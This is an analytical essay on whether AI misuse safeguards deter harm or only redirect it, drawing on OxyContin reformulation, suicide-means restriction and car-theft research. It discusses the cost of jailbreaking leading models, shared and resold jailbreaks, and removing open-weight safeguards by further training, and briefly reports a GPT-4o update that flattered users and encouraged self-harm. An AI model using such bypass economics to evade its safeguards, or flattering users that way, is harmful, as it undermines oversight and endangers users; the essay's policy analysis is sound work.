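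This measure can also mislead when several companies use it. Suppose two commercial models are equally capable and both are guarded. If each company counts the other's model as an available tool, each will conclude that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, and both could relax their safeguards. Attackers would then have an ability that neither company had offered before. A comparison with other models is therefore sound only if it counts what people can actually get from those models with their safeguards on. Open-weight models should be counted at their full capability, because users can remove the safeguards.

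### The argument after October's disclosures

In October 2026, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, including PHP2Shell and one involving the software platform GitLab, became known as "Black October". The timing was awkward for Nathan Lambert, author of the newsletter *Interconnects AI*. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. His evidence was that people had been able to download GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, for over a month, and little seemed to have changed.

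In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view at the end of October, though he admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" undersells the turbulence for anyone who had not expected it. He now expects companies to be forced into an expensive change in how they maintain software, but he does not expect public infrastructure to collapse. He took reports that security teams were overstretched as a sign that the system was working. He still rejects the podcast host Rob Wiblin's April prediction that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

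Lambert's best argument is that a vulnerability is only one part of an attack. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, a real attacker would also have had to set up a website and get people to visit it. If steps like these are what limits crime, a better model adds less harm than its test scores suggest, and a safeguard on that model prevents less harm. The disclosures are weak evidence either way, because they are counts of reported flaws rather than successful attacks, and a rise can mean that defenders are using AI well.

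Fasano and colleagues were more worried about GLM-5.3 in September, before the disclosures. They judged that its weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they accepted that the model could also help defenders. They also noted that the organizations with early access to Mythos Preview had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived.

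This head start makes GLM-5.3's quiet first month weaker evidence of what a leak in April would have done. Before GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had more than four months to find and repair flaws using a model of similar strength, so the month may have been quiet partly because Mythos Preview was kept restricted. Attackers with the same ability in April would have faced software that nobody had yet searched with such a model. However, Epoch AI's results show that repairs can guide attackers to flaws before users receive the fixes, so a head start helps less if fixes arrive slowly.

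## Which people give up when blocked

A safeguard deters people if they give up the harmful act, not just the product. It hasn't deterred someone who switches from a guarded model to an unguarded one.

Some misusers give up much more easily than others. Casual misusers act on a whim or because a tool is at hand, and will spend only a few minutes trying, like someone who once crushed a friend's OxyContin out of curiosity. Beginners want the result more but can't get it without help. Determined misusers have a fixed goal and will spend weeks or a lot of money on it. Most people physically dependent on OxyContin were in this last group. Treatment centers mostly see determined misusers, which helps explain why so few people there said they had quit, while Wolff and colleagues' household survey did not show large numbers of OxyContin misusers trying heroin for the first time.

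Nobody has measured how many people give up after an AI model refuses them. The best evidence that blocked people often don't switch to another method comes from studies of suicide and theft.

### British suicides after household gas lost its poison

British household gas once contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Suppliers gradually removed it, mostly during the 1960s, and the change reached every home that used the gas, whether or not anyone there was at risk of suicide. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that yearly suicides in England and Wales fell by 35 percent between 1963 and 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40 percent of suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

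Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, gives counts for 1958 and 1977. Together, the two sources show when the changes happened (the split by method for 1963 and 1975 is calculated from Clark and Mayhew's percentages):

| Year | Suicides by gas | Suicides by other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2,637 | 2,661 | 5,298 |
| 1963 | about 2,290 | about 3,430 | 5,714 |
| 1975 | almost none | about 3,690 | 3,693 |
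| 1977 | 8 | 3,936 | 3,944 |

Between 1958 and 1977, suicides by other methods rose by 1,275, nearly half the fall in gas suicides. If that whole rise came from people who would otherwise have used gas, R for deaths was (8 + 1,275)/2,637, or 0.49. But suicides by other methods had already risen by about 770 by 1963, when gas suicides had fallen by only about 350. Over the next 12 years, gas suicides fell by almost 2,300 and the others rose by only about 260, so R was roughly 0.1. Much of the earlier rise therefore probably had another cause.

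In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) examined suicides from 1960 to 1971 in Scotland and, separately, in England and Wales. Suicides by gas fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. Kreitman concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced this pattern. However, suicides by other methods generally rose, and in some groups they rose sharply enough to look as if people had switched methods.

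Unemployment could instead explain that rise. Kreitman and Platt's *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* reports a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicides by other methods from 1955 to 1980. This is only modest evidence, because two series that both rise for 25 years will correlate even if neither affects the other. The correlation was 0.70 from 1964 to 1974, when most of the poison disappeared from domestic gas.

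A later re-analysis, *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000), found that a rise in fatal overdoses partly offset the fall in gas suicides among women and younger men. Among older men, overdoses rose only slightly, even though doctors prescribed the more dangerous drugs to them more often. Access to a substitute was evidently not enough to make people use it. But older men's suicides by all other methods also fell, so something besides the change in gas must have been helping them.

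Death counts don't show how many people gave up and how many switched to something they survived. Giving up lowers R by raising g (the share who give up), while switching to something less deadly lowers R by reducing r (the relative harm of the substitute). The British figures are therefore strong evidence that removing the poison saved lives, but weaker evidence about how many people abandoned the attempt.

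### Less favorable results abroad

Other countries also removed carbon monoxide from their gas. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries. Gas suicides fell in all 13 countries where they could calculate the change. Total suicides fell by 10 percent in Scotland but rose by 12 percent in West Germany and 31 percent in the Netherlands.

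Switching from gas can't explain the whole increase in Dutch suicides by other methods. Gas suicides fell from 14.0 to 0.4 per million people, while suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched, that would account for only 40 percent of the rise. Clark and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, argued that a growing tendency to suicide in Scotland and the Netherlands had masked the benefit of safer gas, but they conceded that their evidence did not rule out displacement. Gas had also accounted for only 21 percent of Dutch suicides, about half the English share, so any benefit would have been smaller.

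Lim and colleagues studied whether people switched to other methods after 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides, medicines and car exhaust. They plotted the change in deaths from each restricted poison against the change in deaths by other methods. Full replacement would have produced a slope of −1, but they found a slope of −0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14. They concluded that the changes in deaths by other methods were coincidental.

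This test can't rule out full replacement, because the fitted line predicts the change in the restricted poison from the change in other methods, which varied far more. The middle half of the results spans 3.87 deaths per 100,000 for other methods and 1.57 for the restricted poisons. If every prevented death had been replaced and the remaining variation was unrelated noise, the expected slope would be about −(1.57/3.87)², or −0.16, which is inside the interval.

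The newest overview, *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious. It rated 12 of its 20 reviews as critically low in quality, though not the one by Lim and colleagues. It found that removing carbon monoxide from household gas and car exhaust reduced suicides by those methods, but it also found evidence of switching to other methods.

Whether people switch to another method seems to depend on which method is restricted. In Lester's review of his own group's research, limited access to guns was associated with more suicides by other methods in 12 of 19 analyses, compared with only 2 of 12 for gas, exhaust and medicines. One possible reason is that the gun studies mostly compared places with more and fewer guns, whereas the gas disappeared almost completely. Another is that people who said they would choose a gun found the alternatives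 relatively acceptable, while people who said they would choose an overdose did not.

### Thieves who did not go elsewhere

Criminologists have long asked whether a lock or a camera just moves theft elsewhere, which they call displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the 574 checks for side effects in these evaluations. In 27 percent, crime also fell among targets the measure didn't cover, which is called a diffusion of benefits. This can happen when offenders don't know exactly which targets a measure covers and avoid more than they need to. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

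These percentages are only a rough guide. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that the reviewers recorded anything "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that many of the studies were too weakly designed to give a confident answer. Most studies of displacement have also looked only at nearby places. They would usually have missed a burglar who took up shoplifting or began burgling homes in another city. An AI company that checked only its own other models for displaced misuse would similarly miss misuse that moved elsewhere.

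The engine immobilizer, which keeps a car from starting without the right key, is closer to the safeguards on pills and AI models because the maker adds it to a product that otherwise works as before. The European Union required it in all new cars from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) compared theft rates for 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. The rule applied according to when a car was built, not how likely it was to be stolen, so cars built before and after the change made a good comparison.

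Engine immobilisers cut a protected car's risk of theft by 72 percent, while older cars without the device became 26 percent more likely to be stolen. Van Ours and Vollaard subtracted one figure from the other to get a net fall of 46 percent, and the published version, *The engine immobiliser*, puts it at 40 percent. The subtraction gives only a rough result, because the true total depends on how many cars have the device, and the estimate for older cars was imprecise. Still, theft fell substantially even though thieves had millions of easier cars to choose from. Those easier cars were gradually scrapped, whereas copies of an open-weight model remain available and better models are released.

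The thieves who gave up seem to have been mainly amateurs. Western Australia required immobilizers in used cars as well as new ones from 1999. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products* describes a study that estimated an 8 percent yearly reduction in thefts there. The study attributed this to fewer temporary thefts, which are associated with joyriders, rather than fewer thefts by professionals. About ten years after immobilizers appeared in Europe, thieves found a way to defeat them. According to van Ours and Vollaard, the method took considerable preparation and technical knowledge, so immobilizers were still an obstacle to occasional thieves.

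Very few researchers have asked offenders what they did after a setback. Bennett and Wright asked burglars in a 1984 study, and 43 percent said they would look for another opportunity. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day. People who stop for a day may start again, so an estimate of g depends on how long researchers follow them.

### Short-lived motives and unattractive substitutes

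People gave up in these cases for two reasons. First, their motive was often brief or opportunistic. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* describes suicidal crises as usually short, so a delay can get someone through the dangerous period. Joyriding is also a brief impulse, since a joyrider wants a car that evening. Second, the substitute was unpleasant, unfamiliar or far away. Many people told researchers they would consider only one method of suicide, and a thief who could hot-wire a car did not necessarily know how to steal its keys.

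The second reason matters less for AI models, because another chatbot is often just as familiar and easy to reach. When it is, safeguards must mainly deter people whose motives are weak or passing, and how strong and lasting the motives are varies greatly among kinds of AI misuse.

The closest AI parallel to the British gas case is a person in a suicidal crisis who asks a chatbot about methods. A refusal may delay an attempt, and the model can also direct the person to help. But a refusal withholds only information, whereas taking the poison out of the gas removed a means of suicide, so the British results can't be used to estimate what such a refusal achieves.

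Making sexual images of real people is often opportunistic too. A teenager who asks an ordinary app for a fake nude picture of a classmate may drop the idea if the app refuses. Others will find a less restrictive app or pay someone, as buyers on cybercrime forums did. One determined seller can supply many casual customers, and a safeguard that stops those customers from making pictures themselves may bring the seller more business.

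Petty fraud is a mixed case. Someone who thinks of faking a receipt because a chatbot could do it in seconds may give up when it refuses, but a person who already wants the money can use an image editor, which is familiar and works about as well. Beginners on the cybercrime forums also had an alternative, since ready-made scripts often worked better for them than a chatbot.

State hacking resembles none of the older cases. The people involved have salaries, deadlines and colleagues, and their motive doesn't fade quickly. ChatGPT's refusal delayed the campaign against Japan's prime minister by two weeks at most. Few such users will give up, so a safeguard against them has to work by making the bypass or the substitute less useful.

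The same is true of a planned mass-casualty attack, except that a determined attacker may be a beginner at the technical work. That person may keep trying for months and fail because no available substitute supplies the missing skill. The safeguard would then have prevented the attack because r was low, with g playing no part. That protection would disappear if a capable open-weight model later supplied the skill, whereas a person who had lost interest would probably stay harmless.

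### Fewer misusers but nearly as much harm

Each suicide in the British figures is one death, and stolen cars are roughly comparable, so the number of people who stop is a fair measure of the harm prevented. This doesn't hold for AI misuse, because one capable attacker can do more damage than thousands of curious users.

In a hypothetical group, 1,000 misusers together do 1,000 units of harm. Casual users are 95 percent of the group and cause 20 percent of the harm. The rest are determined users. A safeguard makes 90 percent of the casual users give up, but only 10 percent of the determined ones. Everyone else carries on as before.

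| | Casual | Determined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers before | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Misusers who give up | 855 | 5 | 860 |
| Harm before | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Harm prevented | 180 | 80 | 260 |

The number of misusers falls by 86 percent and the harm by 26 percent. Let p be a group's share of the misusers, h its share of the harm and g the fraction of it that gives up. Then

fall in misusers = p₁·g₁ + p₂·g₂ = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

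fall in harm = h₁·g₁ + h₂·g₂ = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Total harm can even rise while the number of misusers falls. Suppose the 45 determined users who remain switch to a substitute that lets them do 40 percent more harm, as some OxyContin users moved to something more dangerous. Their harm rises from 720 to 1,008 units, and the remaining casual users add 20, for a total of 1,028. That is slightly more than before the safeguard, although 86 percent of the misusers have gone.

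The remaining cases can also make the outcome look worse than it is. In the original example, 140 people still do 740 units of harm, so the average per person rises from 1 unit to 5.3. An investigator who saw only these cases would see misuse becoming more serious, even though total harm had fallen by a quarter.

The choice of measure also affects which improvements look best. Persuading the last 95 casual users to give up would reduce harm by another 20 units, while stopping 5 more determined users would reduce it by 80. A developer who reports the number of blocked users or requests will be inclined to focus on casual users, because progress there is much easier to show.

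All of this depends on how concentrated the harm is. If casual users caused 80 percent of it instead of 20, the same safeguard would prevent 74 percent of the harm. Fake sexual images may be closer to the 80 percent case, since many people each hurt someone they know, while serious hacking is probably closer to the 20 percent case. A single figure for all AI misuse would hide this difference.

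## Where the comparison between pills and AI models holds and fails

The case for expecting AI safeguards to repeat the OxyContin result is an argument by analogy:

1. The product's full capability remains under the safeguard.
2. People still want that capability after the safeguard blocks them.
3. They can get a close substitute.
4. The substitute is at least as harmful as the original product.
5. Therefore the safeguard redirects harm without reducing it.

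In the formula R = b·v + s·r, persistent demand means that nobody gives up. If a substitute is available, everyone who doesn't bypass the safeguard switches to it, so s = 1 − b. Under the fourth premise, r is at least 1.

Even if all four premises are true, R can be below 1, because none of them concerns v, the relative harm of a bypass. Suppose 40 percent of the blocked people find a bypass that does half the original harm, and the rest switch to an equally harmful substitute. R is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1, or 0.8. Many people who kept using OxyContin found a less harmful bypass of this kind when they began swallowing the drug instead of snorting it. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a bypass restores the full harm.

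### Capability in the user's hands or on the provider's computers

The first premise is true of both products, except for models whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the training data.

However, a user can tamper with a tablet in private for as long as it takes, and the maker can't alter it after the sale. A closed model stays on computers where the provider can watch each attempt, ban the user and change the safeguards overnight. Casper and colleagues give an example from April 2025, when OpenAI restored an earlier version of its GPT-4o model after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

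An open-weight model is more like the tablet, but in one respect it is harder to protect. An altered copy of a model keeps working, whereas a user who defeats one tablet consumes it and has to defeat the next. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and the company has no reliable way to disable those copies. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious. Cicero and Ellis set much the same goal for abuse-deterrent tablets.

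### Physical dependence and other reasons to persist

People who are physically dependent on opioids become ill without regular doses. Most people who misuse AI want something that a model can help them get, such as money, a password or a fake picture, and their demand ends when the expected gain is no longer worth the time, money and risk. A safeguard that costs $60 to get around will deter someone who expects to make $50 from a fraud, but not someone who expects to make $5,000.

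According to Barnes, criminologists use the word "hydraulic" for the assumption that a blocked offender always finds another outlet, because it treats offenders as almost compelled to commit crimes. POP Center's *Step 12*, a guide to crime prevention, rejects the assumption even for people with addictions, who may use less of a drug or accept one they like less when supplies fall. It cites a review in which 22 of 55 studies found no displacement, and adds that no study found as much crime displaced as prevented.

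That last claim is too simple. Hesseling's review, *Displacement*, describes two measures whose evaluators concluded that displacement had offset the gain. It also notes that several researchers found drug dealing extremely prone to displacement.

FAR.AI, which compared the cost of jailbreaking four leading models, writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that a refused attacker "is unlikely to give up and walk away". It offers no data for this prediction, which is much more plausible for state hackers than for casual users.

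People who misuse AI as a means to an end are not physically dependent on it, so they are easier to discourage than people dependent on opioids, but they can also switch to other methods more easily. A person in opioid withdrawal needs an opioid, whereas a fraudster can use any method that brings in money, including methods without AI.

Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, proposed analyzing such switches through the "choice-structuring properties" of crimes, which are their opportunities, drawbacks and benefits. According to Hesseling, offenders are most likely to switch to something familiar with a similar mix. Another chatbot fits that description closely. Buying heroin from a dealer and injecting it was a much bigger change for someone who had only ever swallowed or snorted pills, but many people made it.

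### One maker of OxyContin and many developers of AI

When a drug becomes scarce, users can turn to a different drug, or other suppliers can step in with the same one. Alpert and colleagues give methamphetamine as an example of the second. Restrictions on some ingredients raised its price only briefly, because producers switched to unrestricted ones. They argue that no supplier could step in after OxyContin was reformulated, because Purdue was the only legal producer and replaced the tablet nationwide.

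The FDA later made the change permanent. From September 2010, several parties asked it to rule on whether Purdue had withdrawn the old tablet for reasons other than safety, which would have allowed generic copies. The agency answered in April 2013, in its *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013). It reasoned that the two tablets relieved pain equally well but the old one was easier to abuse, so its benefits no longer outweighed its risks. The FDA would therefore approve no copies of it. The old tablet's remaining patent protection expired the same day, according to *FDA Finalizes Decision Permitting Sale*, an article from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory affairs.

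This ruling closed the market for only one kind of tablet. Other crushable generic oxycodone stayed on sale, which is the basis of Zhang and Guth's challenge to the heroin findings. RAPS points out that the FDA declined to make the same ruling for Opana ER, whose original version already had generic competitors.

No AI developer is in Purdue's position, because when Anthropic, for example, adds a classifier to Claude, its competitors' models stay on sale with whatever safeguards they have. FAR.AI estimates that reliably getting past the safeguards of the two strongest models it tested would cost $14,000 or more. That cost is little obstacle to someone who can do the same job with the weakest model for $58.

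No authority controls AI models as the FDA controls medicines. MacCarthy noted in August 2026, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, that the government's voluntary safety review apparently left out open-weight models. The FDA could bar the original OxyContin because the reformulated version offered patients the same benefits. That reasoning would be harder to apply to open-weight models, because a closed model with safeguards doesn't offer everything they do, such as privacy, local control and the freedom to study or adapt the model.

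Suppliers can also serve the people whom a safeguard blocks. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, an uncensored service offered by subscription. The security company Sophos found that Luciferus could generate malware.

Two older cases from Hesseling's review suggest that it matters a lot whether a safeguard covers every version of a product. From January 1971, England required steering locks in new cars only. New cars' share of thefts fell to a third of its earlier level, but the risk to older cars almost doubled. That year, Sweden began requiring identification from everyone who paid by check. Forgeries fell, and the evaluators found no displacement to other crimes.

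The two crimes differ in many other ways, so coverage may not explain the whole contrast. Still, today's AI safeguards resemble the English rule. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard of defenses that some developers already use. If every closed developer adopted it, blocked users would lose their easiest alternatives, but they could turn to open-weight models.

### More routes to a substitute, and a shorter wait

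When a guarded model has an ability that no other model offers, the safeguard protects that ability from misuse until a substitute appears. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups must wait for a substitute. The paper is about developers withholding an entire AI model, but the same reasoning applies to an ability behind a safeguard.

An attacker may get a substitute through independent development, theft, resold access or a foreign company's release. Suppose each route produces a substitute at a constant rate λ per year and the routes are independent. The rates then add up, and the expected wait is

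wait = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

The expected wait is four years with one rival whose rate is 0.25 a year, and one year with four such rivals. The share of a group that still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the group's total rate.

In Commey's baseline, the annual rate of finding a substitute, λ, is 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, 39 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still have no substitute, so the restriction would hold back a larger share of defenders. For people who make no effort to find a substitute, λ is close to zero, and the safeguard keeps blocking them however many alternatives exist. Commey therefore expects safeguards to deter some opportunistic users even on open-weight models, where a skilled user can remove them.

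These rates are assumed rather than measured. Real routes are unlikely to be independent, because a single open-weight release can give every group a substitute on the same day.

### When a worse substitute does less harm

The harm from drug misuse falls mainly on the user, so a worse product is usually more dangerous. Heroin of unknown strength can kill the person who buys it. In most AI misuse, the harm falls on someone else, and a worse product often protects the victim, because malware that doesn't work is of no use to the attacker. This difference is the strongest reason to doubt that r is at least 1 for AI.

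London's post offices are a comparable case. After 1,300 of them installed security screens between cashiers and customers, robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. Failed attempts increased, mostly because robbers turned to threatening staff with guns through the screen, a method the evaluator considered less likely to work. The new method did much less financial harm than the old one, but being threatened with a gun may have been worse for staff, even when the robber left with nothing.

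A weaker AI model can likewise do more harm in some respects than a stronger one with safeguards, because it may run where no provider can monitor its use. Tse and colleagues add that the provider of a closed model can watermark or otherwise label its output, whereas people who run an open-weight model can leave the labels out. If someone blocked by a guarded image generator switches to a private one, the resulting fake may be less polished but harder to detect.

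Some misuse also needs little capability. If a user mainly needs encouragement, a mediocre model that never objects could do as much harm as the best one. *Guardrails Under Test*, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point article that reported the 27-model terrorism benchmark, argues that small amounts of help and encouragement add up over a long conversation. It cites a tracker of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant. These involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, though the tracker doesn't establish that any of those deaths depended on the AI.

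### Bypasses that one person finds for everyone

Someone who defeats an abuse-deterrent tablet gets one tablet's worth of the drug. Alpert and colleagues note that websites spread instructions for defeating the new OxyContin, but each reader still had to carry them out. A jailbreak is often text that anyone can copy, and whoever finds one can also sell access to the jailbroken model. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that a service called Kriminal was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. It advertised to criminals on the open web and offered five subscription levels.

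Suppose 1,000 people try to get past a safeguard, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If nobody shares a method, one person gets through on average. If the first to succeed shares it with the rest, either nobody gets through or everybody does, and the chance that everybody does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

where p is each person's chance of success and N is the number of people trying. With 5,000 people, the chance is over 99 percent. A safeguard that would stop almost everyone working alone can therefore fail against a group that shares what it learns.

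The developer of a closed model can limit the damage by blocking each method once it becomes known. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new jailbreak becomes public every 30 days and works for 5 days. A fraud business that needs the model every day would be shut out for the other 25. Someone who needs a single answer would only have to wait for the next jailbreak. Updates therefore protect better against misuse that needs continued access than against misuse that needs help only once.

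A single successful misuse of an AI model can also do far more harm than any one opioid user could. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) reports that leading developers and government institutes now treat a major terrorist attack using AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical means as a credible concern.

When the stakes are this large, a safeguard that some attackers can get around is more worrying, but even a small reduction in risk is worth more. Suppose an attack that would kill 100,000 people has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. A safeguard that lowers the chance to 0.9 percent prevents 100 expected deaths a year, even though its R of 0.9 looks like near failure.

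### Fraud, hacking and biological weapons

AI safeguards are likely to repeat the OxyContin result, with no clear fall in total harm, where all of the following are true:

- The people who do most of the harm keep trying after a refusal.
- They can reach a substitute that the safeguard doesn't cover.
- The substitute does their particular task about as well.
- Those who stay with the guarded model and bypass its safeguard get most of what they wanted.

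The last condition hardly matters if few people find a bypass. If any of the other conditions is clearly false for the people who do most of the harm, the safeguard should reduce that harm.

| | Fraud | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will blocked people keep trying? | Professionals will, but many casual users won't | State and professional hackers will, but many beginners won't | The few serious attackers probably will |
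| Is there an equally good substitute? | Usually | For routine attacks, but not at first for the newest abilities | Not demonstrated for a novice who needs laboratory skills |
| Is one short-lived bypass enough? | Rarely, for a continuing business | Sometimes | Only if a few answers supply what is missing |
| Is the OxyContin result likely? | Yes, for professional fraud | Yes, once open-weight models catch up | Not while the substitutes remain inadequate |

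Professional fraud fits the OxyContin pattern best. Fraudsters don't need the strongest model to write a convincing message, and they wrote them without AI for a long time. Refusals may still deter casual users. How much fraud each group commits is uncertain, because Bengio and colleagues found that AI scams are well documented but that there is still little systematic data on how common and severe they are.

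Sweden's rule on checks worked at the point of payment, so it didn't matter how a forger had made the check. Similarly, a bank that questions an unusual transfer can stop a fraud whichever model wrote the message. These controls leave the fraudster fewer substitutes than a refusal by one chatbot does.

For hacking, the answer changes with time. A refusal mostly redirects people who carry out routine attacks, but for the newest abilities it gives defenders a head start. In Commey's model, this pays off only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the ability becomes public. If defenders finish at a rate μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and public release comes after τ years, the chance of success is

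μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's rate of 0.95 for attackers and a public release after six months, the chance is about 74 percent if defenders need three months on average (μ = 4) and about 32 percent if they need a year (μ = 1). The same safeguard can therefore help a good deal for a browser that updates itself within days and very little for hospital equipment that is repaired only after years.

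Biological weapons fit the pattern least well, because even a persistent attacker may lack a skill that no substitute supplies.

Open-weight substitutes appear to be catching up with closed models. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model in August 2025 on biological troubleshooting and practical laboratory knowledge, and two Chinese open-weight models performed comparably. In the terrorism benchmark, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what is publicly available online. At least 11 of those 15 were open-weight, since only four of the 27 were closed.

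These tests graded single answers, not months of help with laboratory work. A jailbreak that worked for one afternoon would be enough if a few answers supplied everything an attacker lacked. But an attacker who needed help with one failed experiment after another would need the bypass to keep working through many updates, and the provider would have many chances to notice the project. A capable enough open-weight model would remove both obstacles, and no later safeguard on a closed model could restore them.

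## Measurements that would separate deterrence from substitution

Whether AI safeguards repeat the OxyContin result depends on how many blocked people give up and how much harm the others do elsewhere. Tests before release can't measure either, so the evidence has to come from studies of what people do once a product is on the market. For opioids, the FDA calls these category 4 studies.

### What the FDA wants to know after a painkiller goes on sale

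The FDA requires these studies from every company whose brand-name opioid carries an abuse-deterrent claim. The studies should establish whether selling the product meaningfully reduces abuse and misuse, and the resulting addiction, overdose and death. The FDA's 2015 guidance sets no minimum reduction, because the drugs on the market keep changing.

According to the guidance, the studies should count abuse both overall and by each route. At least one study should cover people at high risk, such as known drug abusers, and others should cover a wider population. The studies should report abuse both as a share of the population and relative to the number of prescriptions or tablets.

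The share of users who misuse an AI model can fall while the number of misusers rises. Suppose a guarded model has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 misuse it. If it grows to 30 million users and 2,000 misusers, the share has fallen by a third, but the number of misusers has doubled.

The guidance calls the choice of comparison drugs critical because they show how much abuse would have fallen without the new tablet. The maker should name its main comparison drugs before collecting data, so it can't pick the most flattering ones afterwards.

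As with OxyContin, comparing a product with another one misleads if blocked users switch to the other one. The problem is worse for AI because the obvious comparison for one company's model is another company's model, which is also the obvious substitute. A safer comparison is a kind of misuse that the new safeguard doesn't cover.

### Why ten years of OxyContin studies left the question open

The FDA's advisers first discussed Purdue's studies ten years after the agency approved the new tablet, a delay that Wolfe called inexcusable. According to slides on the website of the RADARS System (2019), which monitors prescription drug abuse, no abuse-deterrent opioid had yet completed its required studies.

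The FDA's *Data and Methods for Evaluating the Impact of Opioid Formulations* (2017), a paper for a public workshop, explains why these measurements are difficult. Poison centers hear about an unknown and probably small share of overdoses. Someone who dies quickly and alone seldom prompts a call, so poison center records are most likely to miss deaths from the drugs that kill fastest. If OxyContin users switched to such a drug, calls could fall while deaths rose.

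Treatment centers join and leave the survey networks, which changes the mix of patients. Patients also confuse similar tablets, and the order in which a questionnaire lists the products seems to influence their answers. Insurance claims alone don't identify the opioid product involved in an overdose, except for methadone.

Most of these sources record only one thing, such as abuse, treatment or death, and researchers can't link their records. Someone who stopped using OxyContin in 2011 and died of a heroin overdose in 2013 would count as a success in one set of records and as an unrelated death in another. Purdue's studies of poison-center calls and treatment questionnaires had this weakness.

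Even when a study follows individual patients, its result can depend on how long it follows them. *Abuse-deterrent formulations and opioid-related harms in North Carolina, 2010-2018* compared patients taking long-acting opioids that had an abuse deterrent with patients taking ones that did not. It found no notable relationship between the deterrent and overdoses through six months. Patients on the abuse-deterrent drugs had a lower risk of a diagnosed opioid use disorder in the first six weeks, but a higher risk from the seventh week to the sixth month.

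### Partial equivalents for AI

Several kinds of work in 2026 cover parts of category 4. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test how models and safeguards perform, but these tests are closer to the FDA's premarket studies than to category 4. Anthropic's and OpenAI's misuse reports rarely include what people do after moving to other platforms. Hughes and colleagues used a forum archive covering more than 15 years, which gives a baseline from before ChatGPT. None of this work measures misuse of both a guarded model and its alternatives before and after a safeguard changed.

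Forum research could come closer to separating deterrence from substitution. After the OxyContin reformulation, *Monitoring of Internet Forums to Evaluate Reactions* measured how much people on drug message boards discussed OxyContin, whether they recommended it for abuse, and what they wrote about defeating the new tablet. For the first two measures, it compared OxyContin with two other opioids, Vicodin and Dilaudid. Researchers could study forum posts about an AI model with safeguards in the same way, before and after a classifier update, with open-weight models among the comparisons.

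The FDA's guidance treats forum posts, street prices and data on users' attitudes as supportive information. They can add context, but a drug maker can't submit them in place of a formal study. The same limit applies to forum posts about AI misuse, because what people write may differ from what they do.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a provider tightens its safeguard and then sees less misuse on its platform. Several explanations fit, and they predict different things elsewhere:

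| Explanation | Misuse of the guarded model | Misuse of alternatives | Total incidents | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked people give up | Falls | No change | Falls | May rise, if mostly casual users quit |
| Blocked people find a bypass | Dips, then recovers | No change | Little change | Same, or lower if the bypass gives only partial help |
| They switch to an equal substitute | Falls | Rises | No change | No change |
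| They switch to a weaker substitute | Falls | Rises | Falls if more attempts fail | Same or lower |
| They switch to a more harmful substitute | Falls | Rises | Same or higher | Rises |
| Misuse is declining for other reasons | Falls | Falls | Falls | No change |

Misuse of the guarded model falls in five of the six rows, so this measure, the easiest for a provider to collect, is the least useful for telling the rows apart. Total misuse falls both when people give up and when misuse is declining anyway, so distinguishing those two cases requires measuring misuse of the alternatives.

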